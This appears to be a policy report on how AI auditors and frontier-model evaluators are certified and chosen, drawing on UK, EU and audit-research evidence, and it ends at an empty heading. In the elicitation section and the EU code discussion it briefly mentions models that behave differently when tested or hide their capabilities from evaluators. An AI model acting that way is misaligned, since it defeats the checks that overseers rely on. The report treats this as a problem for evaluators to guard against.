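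The list does not require auditors to test a model. They must be able to write test plans for the audit and must know that technical verification is one way to collect evidence, along with interviews and observation. At the recruitment software company in the earlier example, a certified lead auditor should be able to check that somebody tested the ranking software for bias, that the test followed the company's procedure, and that a manager acted on the result. The syllabus does not prepare the auditor to repeat the test or to notice that it used the wrong data.

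The four competencies about AI are elementary. Auditors must be able to explain the main concepts of AI, tell machine learning from deep learning and neural networks, interpret the stages of an AI system's life cycle, and apply the principles of managing them. The accompanying knowledge list includes "soft computing" and "semantic computing", terms from an earlier period of AI research, but not language models.

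This syllabus is reasonable for its purpose because ISO/IEC 42006 lets members of an audit team pool their technical knowledge. The certificate therefore suits someone who will work alongside technical specialists. The danger is that a client will hire the certificate holder without the specialists.

One item on the list of what auditors must know, how to apply the "benefit of the doubt", would be out of place in a safety assessment. In a management system audit, it protects the company from findings that the auditor cannot support, which is fair when the question is whether the company follows its own procedures. In a safety case, however, the developer has to show that the system is safe, and missing evidence should count against it. An auditor who moved into safety assessment would therefore have to stop giving the benefit of the doubt.

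Nearly half of ISACA's AAIA examination covers AI operations, including data management, testing techniques and threats to AI systems. People who pass it have probably learned more about how AI goes wrong than the lead auditor syllabus requires. But the questions are multiple choice, so passing does not show that someone can test an AI system.

### Elicitation, deception and misuse

Evaluators of frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest existing capability, worry about more unusual problems. A test may understate what a model can do unless the testers put enough work into elicitation, which means bringing out the model's full capability. A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. It may also help people carry out biological or cyber attacks.

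PECB's syllabus for lead auditors covers none of this. Its closest topic to deception is the competence about irregularities, which concerns the audited company's conduct. The 2025 AIGP syllabus included the legal duties of companies that provide general-purpose models, so a certificate holder may know that the EU requires some of these companies to evaluate their models. The syllabus did not cover elicitation or deceptive behaviour.

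ISACA's two examinations deal with cyber security mostly from the defender's side. A security manager has to know how an attacker might corrupt training data or trick a company's chatbot into revealing secrets. Assessing whether a model could help an attacker break into somebody else's network is a different task, and it requires people who can attack networks themselves.

Suppose the developer in the imagined safety case argues that its new model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, because it got nearly every question wrong on a test of laboratory skills. A certified lead auditor could establish that the developer planned the test, kept the results and put somebody in charge of acting on them. But none of the 47 competencies would prompt the auditor to ask whether the model would have done better with different instructions, more attempts or access to software tools. Some auditors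 would ask anyway because of what they had learned elsewhere, and the official should then trust them because of that experience rather than the certificate.

### Has anyone accredited these certificates?

The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025 by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), reports that it was "difficult to ascertain" the quality of the certificates on the market and that none came from an organisation accredited by the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS).

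The second part of that finding was loosely worded. PECB already offered ISO/IEC 42001 certificates at the time, and UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2023) shows that it had accredited PECB by March of that year. But the accreditation covered certificates in information security and quality management, so the government was right if it meant that UKAS had not accredited any certificate in AI assurance.

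That is no longer true either. UKAS extended PECB's accreditation to its lead auditor and lead implementer certificates on 18 August 2026, and UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026), issued on 3 November, lists both. In the United States, ANAB has accredited the equivalent certificates from another certifier, TRECCERT, which offers them online with remote supervision for a standard price of €699 each.

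PECB claims to be the first certifier in the world with UKAS accreditation for such certificates, and TRECCERT claims to be the first in the world with accreditation from any national body. Both claims can be true only if TRECCERT was accredited earlier, and its announcement is undated.

Accreditation gives a relying party some assurance, because an accreditor has checked how each certifier runs its scheme. TRECCERT claims more, describing its certificate holders' competence as "independently proven", but accreditation did not require ANAB to check whether they audit well.

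PECB makes a different mistake when it announces accreditation for certifying people who are "implementing and auditing AI systems", because the scheme covers AI management systems. Three-quarters of the syllabus is about how to run an audit, but a reader of the announcement could easily conclude that UKAS now vouches for people's ability to audit a model.

The accreditation also covers only the two certificates on the schedule. The provisional auditor certificate is not listed, although PECB's description of it mentions UKAS among the bodies that accredit PECB. A buyer who reads the description quickly will probably assume that UKAS has approved the certificate too. Another title may follow. Intellectual Property Office's *Trade Mark Journal No.2026/035* (2026) has an entry for "PECB Certified AI Auditor", dated 1 July 2026, but that title is not on the November schedule either.

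The government's more important complaint, that buyers cannot easily judge the quality of certificates, is still largely true. Buyers can now choose an accredited certificate for auditing AI management systems, but they have much less information to help them choose someone to test a model for bias.

### Three routes to better quality

The government had a commercial reason to care about this. It estimated that Britain's AI assurance market had 524 companies in 2024, which employed about 12,500 people and added £1.01 billion to the economy. It thought that contribution could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if more organisations adopted AI. But customers had no good way to tell whether the work they bought was sound. DSIT cited a World Privacy Forum report that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could themselves cause harm.

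DSIT asked the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, to help find out what AI auditors need to know. The research found that every auditing role requires knowledge of risks and how to reduce them, of legal and ethical compliance, and of the sector being audited. Auditors must also be able to evaluate a system's wider effects on society as well as its technical compliance. Governance auditors need more leadership and strategic skill, while technical assessors need a deeper understanding of complex AI systems.

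The research also found that audit firms mostly train their own staff, because outside courses are expensive and of little practical use to auditors. Existing certificates, including the AIGP, may supply some of the skills, but there was no clear and accessible way into the job. This reflects fairly badly on the certificates, because the firms that employ AI auditors know the work better than most buyers do, and they were relying on their own training.

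DSIT then compared three ways to improve quality. Suppose a small firm offers bias audits to the recruitment software company. Under professionalisation, the firm's analysts would each obtain a certificate or join a register. Under process certification, the firm would obtain a quality mark for its method of testing for bias. Under accreditation, UKAS would assess whether the firm as a whole was competent to do the work.

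DSIT worried that process certification would be slow and expensive, especially for small firms. It pointed to cyber security, where certification under the international Common Criteria scheme took six months to a year on average and many companies decided against it because of the cost. AI assurance firms adapt their methods to each client, so a certificate for a single method might cover only part of a job and would make the method harder to update. DSIT also objected that certifying a process could suggest agreement about good practice where there was none.

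Accrediting assurance firms was difficult because their services vary so much that DSIT could not see how to write general requirements for all of them, and because there were few technical standards to accredit them against. UKAS had started its pilot for firms that certify AI management systems, but such certification was a small part of the market.

DSIT thought professionalisation had the most potential in the near term. Its model was the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets a general standard of competence for the cyber security profession and recognises specialisms within it. DSIT admitted that this approach depends on good training, which hardly existed, and that the boundaries of the AI assurance profession would be hard to draw. It also thought it might be too early to set up a regulated body.

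The argument against process certification also applies to certifying people. If experts don't agree on how to audit a system for bias, an examiner cannot fairly mark a question about it, and a certificate for individuals will also falsely imply that experts agree. DSIT partly avoided this problem by postponing certification and asking for a code of ethics and a skills framework first. People can agree that an auditor should not hide a finding from a client long before they agree on which statistical test to use. DSIT's decision is therefore more defensible as an easy first step than as a solution to the quality problem.

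DSIT describes professional certification as an opportunity to develop knowledge, and registration as an assessment of the skills and experience that someone already has. Under ISO/IEC 17024, however, certification is itself such an assessment, and training is separate. This difference may cause trouble when the new profession has to choose between certification and registration, because its members will first have to agree on what the terms mean.

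### Who should certify AI auditors?

In a July 2025 study from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners about this question. The practitioners agreed that assessors need technical, legal and risk management knowledge, but disagreed about how to apply it, how much of each kind assessors need, and who should certify them.

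All the obvious candidates have drawbacks. A training company knows what it teaches but profits when people pass. A professional association can enforce a code of conduct, but it also depends on its members' fees. A government body would have more authority but would have to recruit its examiners from the same small group of experts.

Some interviewees doubted that certificates had any value. They feared that certificates would become outdated quickly, or that holding one would mark a person as inexperienced. The second fear makes sense in a new field, where clients already know the most experienced auditors by their work. Those auditors have much less reason than newcomers to take an examination, and a certificate that attracts mostly newcomers is weaker evidence of competence.

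Interviewees also worried that certification might not make practice consistent enough to improve it. An examination could help by having every candidate judge whether the same two-page impact assessment is good enough, but only if the examiners could agree on the right answer.

Groves and colleagues recommend certification in modular tracks. The profession would first separate the skills every assessor needs, such as navigating a risk management process, from those specific to a field such as finance or social media. An auditor might take a general module, then one on recruitment and one on language models, and the certificate would list all three.

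A buyer would learn much more about the holder's field from a certificate of this kind than from a general title such as "AI auditor". Such a certificate could also ease the fear that certificates go out of date quickly, because the certifier could let the module on language models expire after a year and the one on audit ethics after five. TÜV Rheinland's functional safety certificates are already similar in that they name a topic, such as machinery.

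However, each module needs its own examination, experts and pass mark. Examining candidates properly is hardest in fast-changing areas, where narrow modules are most useful. For example, a module on auditing AI agents might attract 30 candidates in its first year, which is too few to show whether the questions work. By the time the certifier had enough results, the technology might have changed.

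### The British consortium

The government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium in June 2026 to start building the profession. BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, leads the consortium, and Emma McGuigan, a BCS fellow, chairs it. The other core members are UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Chartered Quality Institute and two independent experts, Adam Leon Smith and Wendy Hall. BCS announced that the consortium would initially run for one year.

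BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* sets out what the consortium has to produce in that year:

- a framework of the skills and competencies that AI assurance requires
- a voluntary code of ethics, with a process for registering people who follow it
- requirements for the information that assessors need from their clients
- recommendations on data standards and on matching the British framework to those of other countries
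- recommendations on how to expand the profession and eventually give it formal recognition

The work on information access may matter as much as the work on skills. A competent auditor can do little if the client withholds the training data, and assurance firms report lack of access as one of their main obstacles. A client might also disclose too much and expose its system to attack, so an agreed list of what to disclose would protect both sides.

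Certification comes later, and techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) names AI auditing as its likely starting point because it is the most mature part of the market. techUK, a trade association for technology companies, leads the consortium's industry advisory group.

BCS has an interest in the outcome. It already registers IT professionals, had called for the registration of people who work in AI assurance, and has pointed out that its recommendations feature throughout the government's roadmap. Engineering Council's *Industry news* reports a YouGov survey of more than 2,000 adults in which 82% thought that IT professionals in high-impact AI roles should be on a professional register, and 75% said they would trust an IT professional more for being on one. This is good evidence of public demand for a register. It also means a register that admitted poor auditors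 could do real harm, because people would trust them for being on it.

BSI sells audits of AI management systems, and UKAS accredits the firms that sell them. Both know the work well, and a consortium without them would struggle to produce anything that firms could use. But neither has much reason to conclude that these audits give buyers too little information. The Ada Lovelace Institute is better placed to say this, because people it interviewed did.

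The consortium had not published any of these documents by early December 2026. techUK's *One year on* (2026), the notice for an event on 28 September, described the code of ethics, the skills framework and the map of information needs as "underway" and set out a plan to test the emerging framework against practitioners' experience. The sector had neither an agreed competency framework nor a professional body to uphold standards, the same as a year earlier. This is not especially slow, since the consortium first met in the summer and its year runs until June 2027.

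The roadmap deals with the most capable AI systems separately, through an £11 million fund for new methods of assuring them. DSIT planned to open the first round in spring 2026, but in September techUK was still inviting its members to discuss the fund's priorities as it opened for applications. The National Physical Laboratory has set up a Centre for AI Measurement to support the same aims. techUK says that the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, is involved in that work. The institute is not a core member of the consortium, and the published tasks for the code of ethics and the skills framework do not mention frontier models.

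## Do qualifications and experience predict good judgment of risk?

A register of AI auditors, which the British consortium may eventually recommend, would help buyers only if the auditors on it did better work than those who were not. The most useful evidence on whether people with credentials do better work comes from scientists, factory inspectors, pollution auditors and accountants, because somebody could check their answers.

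### Status and accuracy among scientists

In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman, McBride and colleagues tested whether the experts their peers rate most highly give the most accurate answers. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand in 2010 for 123 people who worked in medicine, epidemiology, animal and plant health, and ecology. Some had modest training, while others had decades of experience and more than 200 publications.

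The participants introduced themselves briefly, in some workshops for only about a minute. They then rated themselves and everyone else from 0 to 10 on how well each person would answer questions about the workshop's subject. Next, they answered five to ten factual questions about quantities. The organisers had taken the correct answers from sources such as unpublished experiments and regulatory databases. For each quantity, participants gave a lowest and highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the range contained the true value. They then saw one another's answers, usually discussed them, and answered again in private.

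People agreed closely about who would do well. The correlation between self-ratings and peer ratings was between 0.68 and 0.94 in every workshop, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Peers also gave higher ratings to people with more years of experience. But the ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. In the table, a negative number means that highly rated people came closer to the truth:

| Workshop | People | Peer rating and error, first answers | Peer rating and error, second answers |
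|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity, Melbourne | 21 | −0.39 | 0.12 |
| Biosecurity, Christchurch | 24 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| Frog biology | 13 | 0.19 | −0.47 |
| Public health | 25 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Risk analysis | 20 | −0.31 | −0.44 |
| Weed ecology | 14 | −0.37 | −0.33 |

None of the 12 correlations is statistically significant, and Burgman and colleagues conclude that the only way to identify accurate experts is to test them. Nine of the 12 are negative, though, which slightly favours higher-status experts, and the average, weighted by workshop size, is about −0.2 in both rounds. With 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant, so these workshops could easily have missed a modest advantage. Five to ten questions also measure a person's accuracy only roughly. A relying party can probably learn something from status, but a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of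 the variation in accuracy between people.

A later exercise about the Great Barrier Reef, with 76 participants, gave similar results. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports no clear difference in performance by title (such as professor or doctor), type of employer or age. However, the 54 people who had written at least one technical report or scientific paper were better calibrated than the 22 who had not, meaning their stated confidence was closer to how often they were right.

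In Burgman and colleagues' workshops, discussion improved average accuracy every time. The group's average after discussion was usually at least as accurate as the answers of its most highly rated member. This comparison slightly favors the group because it uses that member's answers from before the discussion.

### When does experience improve judgment?

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein came from rival schools. Kahneman's studied errors of judgment, while Klein's studied how experienced people, such as firefighters, make good decisions under pressure. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they tried to establish when each school was right. They concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust if the environment is regular enough for some cues to predict what will happen and the expert has had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear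 feedback.

A regular environment can still involve luck. A good poker player loses many hands, but good play wins more often in the long run, and the player sees the result of each hand within minutes. Weather forecasters are in a similar position, because they learn within days whether it rained.

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, asked whether experts' estimates of major accident risk deserve the extra weight people give them. They reviewed research from several fields and considered three advantages an expert might have over a layperson.

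One advantage experts may have is information about past events, but it helps less than one might expect. In one experiment, insurance underwriters were only marginally better than laypeople at some judgments about death rates, although they worked with such data. Major accidents are too rare and too different from one another to provide many useful comparisons. Experts who rely on past cases tend to give narrower ranges than laypeople without being more accurate.

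A general talent for forecasting may also help. In a large competition, some people, known as "superforecasters", consistently predicted world events better than others, though some of them may simply have known more about politics. The only way to identify such people is by their past results, and nobody has a long record of predicting rare accidents.

Rae and Alexander find it plausible that experts have an advantage because they understand causes. An engineer can calculate whether a beam will hold or how a fire will spread, because the answer depends on a few well-understood physical laws. The advantage shrinks when the answer also depends on what people will do. For example, scientists can estimate how a given rate of carbon emissions will affect the temperature, but they have much less of an advantage in predicting how governments will respond.

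Experts are also prone to ordinary biases. If a document describes operator errors at length and mechanical failures briefly, they tend to conclude that operators are the main danger. This is a particular problem for outside assessors, who work from documents that the developer selects.

Rae and Alexander add that safety assessors seldom receive the feedback they would need to improve. They cite an argument that the failure rates in safety standards are too low for anyone to demonstrate, even at SIL 1, the lowest level. That seems too pessimistic for a shutdown function that rarely has to act. SIL 1 allows it to fail on almost one demand in ten, and 29 realistic trials without a failure would give 95% confidence that it does better than that:

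> 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

SIL 4 allows fewer than one failure in 10,000 demands, and showing this with the same confidence would require about 30,000 trials. At one real emergency a year, that would take 30,000 years. Rae and Alexander argue that an expert who gives a number in such cases is really endorsing the design and the process behind it.

Safety assessment consists of several kinds of judgment, and some meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions much better than others:

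| Judgment | Are there reliable cues? | When does the assessor learn the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Will this pressure sensor drift out of calibration? | Yes | Within months, from routine tests |
| Does the safety case rely on evidence that nobody collected? | Usually | Soon, if a second assessor checks it; otherwise perhaps never |
| Would operators notice a stuck valve? | Some | Occasionally, after a drill or a near miss |
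| Is the chance of a fatal explosion below one in 10,000 a year? | Few | Almost never |

Experience should make an assessor better at judging sensors and spotting missing evidence, but it may also make them more confident in their estimates about explosions without making those estimates more accurate.

The feedback that assessors do get can be misleading. Suppose an assessor approves 20 plants, each with a one in 1,000 chance of a fatal explosion every year. The chance that none of them will explode in the next ten years is 82%. If the plants were ten times safer, it would be 98%. In either case, the assessor will probably see ten years without an explosion and may conclude that the approvals were sound.

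### What made factory auditors record more violations?

Auditors who check factory working conditions can see hazards, such as a locked fire exit, before an accident happens. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large company carried out the audits between 2004 and 2009, mostly for brands that bought from the factories. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations of rules on matters such as child labour, wages, working hours and fire safety.

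The analysis compared audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories could not distort the results. The audit company assigned auditors mainly by language and availability and does not seem to have sent its best-trained people to the worst factories. These were the estimated effects:

| Feature of the audit | Change in violations recorded |
|---|---|
| One more in-house course taken by the best-trained team member | +0.14 |
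| All-female team instead of all-male | +0.35 |
| Mixed team instead of all-male | Nearly +0.5 |
| A team member had audited the factory before | −0.3 |
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | −0.6 |
| A team member had a graduate degree | No clear effect |
| More of the team had training in a certification standard | No clear effect |

Teams with longer-serving auditors also recorded more violations, though each extra year made less difference.

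The in-house courses taught skills auditors needed on site, such as interpreting labour law and spotting manipulated payroll records. Their effect was small. A team would need about seven more courses to find one more violation.

The result for graduate degrees is weaker evidence than it looks. Nearly all the auditors had a bachelor's degree and 87% of the teams had nobody with a master's, so the data cannot show how people without degrees would have performed. The result for certification training is also easy to misread, because the training covered the rules of schemes that certify factories, such as SA8000, a standard for working conditions, and was not a personal certificate for auditors.

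Short and colleagues counted the violations that auditors recorded because the true number was unknown. A team that records more may be more observant or merely fussier. The researchers cite research finding that new government inspectors sometimes report everything because they lack the confidence to judge what is serious. The study's count also gives a blocked exit the same weight as inadequate first-aid supplies.

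In 2012, a fire killed hundreds of people at a factory in Pakistan, weeks after auditors had certified that it met the SA8000 standard. Locked emergency exits and barred windows, both clear violations of the standard, trapped some of the workers. Recognising a locked exit does not require a graduate degree, so it is more likely that the auditors did not check the exits, that the factory unlocked them for the visit, or that the auditors saw the problem and did not report it.

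Who paid for the audit made about as much difference as four training courses. Payers were not randomly assigned, so this could partly reflect other differences between the audits.

### The Gujarat experiment

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) assigned payment at random. They worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants must submit an audit every year. The plants chose and paid their auditors.

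The auditors had respectable credentials. Each team needed four members, with degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, and at least two needed a year's experience. The regulator recertified each team every two years and could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Yet plants could buy an audit for as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), often less than it cost to measure the pollution, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

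The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. Duflo and colleagues randomly selected half of the plants in each of two regions for a new system:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee that covered the cost of proper measurements.
- An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

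Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit, often with readings just below it. The new system reduced false reports by 80%, to about 6% of audits. The plants also polluted less, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn the truth.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully for plants in the new one. They had the same degrees, experience and recertification in both cases, so a lack of competence cannot explain most of the false reports.

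A false report looks the same whether the auditor missed the problem or hid it, but the remedies differ, so relying parties need to separate competence from incentives. More training would have done little for the auditors in Gujarat, who evidently knew how to take a reading. The Grenfell assessor would not have understood how fire spreads in a high-rise block any better if paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Researchers need to make the same distinction. If certified auditors mostly work for buyers and uncertified ones mostly work for suppliers, researchers who simply compare the two groups will attribute to certification an effect of who pays.

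Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they could not measure the effect of each one, though other evidence suggests that the accuracy payments helped. A regulator that copied only the central fund might therefore get a much smaller improvement.

### How often do licensed accountants fall short?

Financial auditing already has the institutions that AI auditing lacks, including demanding examinations, state licences and a regulator that checks finished work. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects a selection of audits each year. It counts an audit as seriously deficient if the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the rates for the six largest firms:

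| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB found serious deficiencies in 46% of audits in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The combined rate for the Big Four fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. A staff report in October 2026 found that quality had continued to improve across a broad range of firms in 2025 (Bramwell, 2026, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*). Results were much worse for audits of brokerage firms. Inspectors found faults in 66% of those they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

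These figures overstate how often audits are deficient, because inspectors mostly choose risky audits and focus on the hardest parts. In the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026), all three deficient audits were among the 48 that inspectors chose for their risk, and none were among the 12 they chose at random. The PCAOB warns that results may not be comparable between years or firms. A deficiency also does not mean that the company's accounts were wrong. Inspectors found no incorrect opinions in the Deloitte audits they reviewed.

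The fall to 8% may not entirely reflect better audits. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) argues that the regulator may have become more lenient after the government replaced most of its board and cut its budget, though it describes this explanation as speculative. Earlier trends would have led to a rate of about 14% to 17%. The article puts the odds of so large a fall happening by chance at one in 14,000, but this does not show whether the auditors or the inspectors changed. EY attributes its own improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that an international survey of audit regulators found a small increase in inspection findings in 2025.

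Whichever explanation is right, licensed accountants led all of these audits, so the licence cannot explain why EY's rate fell from 37% to 5% in two years, or why BDO's was 34% when Deloitte's was 5%. A client would have learned more from the firm's inspection record than from the partner's licence. These figures can't be used to measure how much the licence helps, because there were no unlicensed auditors for comparison.

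### Can experts find planted errors?

An examination with planted faults, like the one imagined for shutdown assessors, would measure judgment more directly. *Don't overthink it* describes a similar experiment, in which experts and novices looked for errors in diagrams of business processes. High-performing experts were better than other participants at recognising diagrams without errors, but they did not find errors more often than the lower-performing experts, and they were more inclined to answer "no error" when there was one.

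This suggests that expertise can make people more willing to accept what they see, which would be dangerous in a safety assessor. The evidence is only indirect, because a misused symbol in a diagram breaks a formal rule, whereas a well-organised safety case can still rest on a false assumption about how people will behave.

The experiment also shows why a good test has to count false alarms as well as missed errors. A test that counted only missed errors would give a perfect score to someone who objected to every page of a safety case, and counting only false alarms would reward approving everything. Short and colleagues had only the number of recorded violations, so they could not measure the two separately.

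### The best case for credentials

Most people in these studies had already passed some kind of selection. The organisers of Burgman and colleagues' workshops invited people with relevant training and experience, nearly all the factory auditors had degrees, and licensed accountants led the audits that the PCAOB inspected. Among people who are already qualified, further qualifications may do little to identify the best, although the first qualification still keeps out people who could not do the job at all.

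Some evidence suggests that qualifications and experience can predict good judgment of risk. Burgman and colleagues note that experts generally estimate facts in their own field better than laypeople do. In the Great Barrier Reef exercise, participants who had written at least one report or paper were better calibrated, though having a title made no clear difference. New York City's law requires no qualifications for bias auditors. A basic statistics exam might improve the audits there, even if it could not identify the best auditors.

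Credentials may also encourage honesty because the issuer can revoke them. Duflo and colleagues suggest that better pay may have made auditors more honest by giving them more to lose if the regulator disqualified them. But the regulator already had that power under the old system, when 29% of audits contained false reports. The threat probably mattered only once somebody was checking the readings, so this argument supports credentials only if the issuer investigates the holders' work.

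Kahneman and Klein's conditions imply that credentials should predict good judgment best in jobs where people receive good feedback. The factory audits provide some support, since training in practical detection was associated with more recorded violations. A certificate based on how candidates perform on many realistic cases, with prompt correction, should therefore be better evidence of good judgment than one based on years of service.

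### Do the results apply to rare catastrophes?

The findings on incentives probably apply best to rare catastrophes. A client who wants a favourable report wants it however rare the danger is, and the rarer the danger, the less likely the assessor who provides one is to be found out. Gujarat's remedy is also harder to apply to these risks. The agency could measure a plant's pollution again within weeks, but nobody can check an estimate of the yearly chance of an explosion that way. A regulator could still repeat some of the assessor's tests or give the same documents to a second assessor. That would catch carelessness and dishonesty, though both assessors might make the same mistake about the overall risk.

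Status is a less promising guide to good judgment. In a study by Burgman and colleagues, experts answered factual questions in their own fields, and their peers could not reliably predict who would do well. Peers have even less evidence about who judges rare catastrophes well, because they have hardly ever seen anyone proved right or wrong. Such proof can take decades. *Long range subjective probability* scores forecasts that specialists made in 1988 and 1997 about changes in national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons, some of which nobody could fully check until 2022.

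A panel may help if its members make different mistakes. Suppose the true value is 100 and two experts estimate 80 and 130. Their errors are 20 and 30, but their average of 105 is off by only 5. If both estimates are too high, at 130 and 150, their average is off by 40, which is no better than the average of their errors. Rae and Alexander recommend simple averaging for this reason, and found no evidence that more complicated ways of combining opinions are more accurate. But experts who have all seen the same long period without an accident may well err in the same direction, and their agreement would then make everyone too confident.

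Another option is to test experts on related questions. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the Classical Model, in which experts first answer questions whose answers the organisers know, and the best performers then get more weight on the real question. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) list uses in nuclear safety, civil aviation and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. Bolger and Rowe object that the test questions mainly reward skill in expressing uncertainty, so someone who knows less about the subject could outscore a specialist. Cooke replies that the weights are meant to reward this skill, and that there is no reason to think experts lose it on the real question. Rae and Alexander note that this dispute was still going on 25 years after Cooke introduced the method. It may never be settled for rare catastrophes, because there is no known answer to score the experts against.

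Rae and Alexander therefore want experts to describe how an accident could happen and how strong the evidence is, and to put less emphasis on a single number. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes a similar argument about forecasts that AI will destroy humanity. If two people announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, others would ask for their evidence before acting on the number.

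This advice helps an official decide which parts of an assessor's report to trust. An experienced engineer's warning that a valve can stick without anyone noticing deserves a lot of weight, because it depends on a mechanism engineers understand and can test. The same engineer's estimate that the plant will kill someone once in a million years deserves much less, whatever certificates the engineer holds. The official must still make a judgment about probability, since allowing a plant to open in effect means deciding that an explosion is unlikely enough.

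## How are the people who evaluate frontier models chosen today?

The companies that build frontier models and the governments that regulate them mostly decide for themselves who is good enough to test the models. Evaluators have no equivalent of the accountant's licence. Most of the written rules for choosing them are less than two years old, and the most explicit are European.

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable models. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, these companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta has not signed.

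### The European criteria

The safety chapter that the European Commission (2025) published deals with evaluators in two appendices. Appendix 3.4 covers every team that tests a model, inside or outside the company. The team must combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk in question, such as biology if the danger is a biological weapon. The appendix lists three "indicative qualifications", any one of which can support a claim to either kind of knowledge:

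- a doctorate, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience, relevant to the risk
- having designed or developed a method of evaluating models for that risk, if the method is published and either peer-reviewed or widely used
- three years' work in a directly relevant field or, if the field is new, equivalent experience from study or from work in a field whose knowledge carries over

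Appendix 3.5 requires the developer to use independent external evaluators as well as running its own tests. An external evaluator is "adequately qualified" if it meets three conditions, of which only the first concerns competence: it has significant expertise in the risk and is skilled and experienced in evaluating models, it has appropriate information security, and it has agreed to protect any commercial secrets it needs to see.

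Suppose the developer in the earlier example, whose model supposedly cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, is considering four people. On a plain reading of the two appendices, they would fare as follows:

| Candidate | Indicative qualification for this risk? | Adequately qualified to evaluate the model alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Virologist with a doctorate who has never tested an AI model | Yes, the doctorate | No |
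| Engineer who designed a widely used, published test of models' biological skills | Yes, the test | Probably, if the engineer knows enough biology |
| Engineer who designed a widely used, published test of models' hacking skills | Not from the test | No |
| Certified lead auditor of AI management systems | Not from the certificate | No |

The virologist and the second engineer might qualify together, since an external evaluator can be an organisation. Audit teams under ISO/IEC 42006 can also qualify collectively.

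Designing an evaluation method is probably the best evidence of the three, because other people can check the method for faults. But as with engineers' CVs, a method with 20 authors may not show who did the difficult part. The Great Barrier Reef exercise offers a little support for counting publications but none for titles such as "doctor", and three years' work shows only that the person stayed employed.

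Two of the three qualifications include the word "equivalent", which the code does not define. Without a definition, a self-taught engineer who is better than most people with doctorates can qualify, but almost anyone else could too.

The code partly makes up for these loose criteria by regulating the tests themselves. Evaluations must be internally valid (accurate in the test setting), externally valid (a fair guide to how the model behaves outside it) and reproducible by other researchers. Teams must use state-of-the-art elicitation and minimise the risk that the model deceives them by hiding what it can do. Their elicitation skills must at least match those of the people who might misuse the model. A competent reader could look for these skills in the team's work, but a doctorate in virology is not evidence of them.

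Developers must also give evaluators enough time, computing power and access. Under the code, 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. Where appropriate, evaluators should see the model's internal activity and test the version with the fewest safeguards. A developer may not store or analyse an external evaluator's inputs and results without permission. Without enough access, a highly qualified team may be no more useful than a mediocre one. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, notes that outside evaluators can typically only send requests to a model and read its answers.

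### When a search finds nobody

A developer does not need external evaluators if its new model is no more dangerous than one that has already been through the full process or was on the market before the code appeared. To qualify, the developer must compare the two models' scores on quick tests and know of no difference between them that would materially increase the risk.

Under the code, a developer may also proceed without outside evaluators if it searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but fails to appoint anyone adequately qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

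Without such an exemption, a shortage of experts could block the release of a harmless model or push a developer to hire someone unsuitable just to comply. But the developer sets the fee, timetable and contract terms, and decides which applicants are good enough. A search on poor terms could easily fail. The code does not quantify the extra uncertainty, and a developer that was confident in its model before the search will probably still be confident afterwards.

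### The AI Office's scoring system

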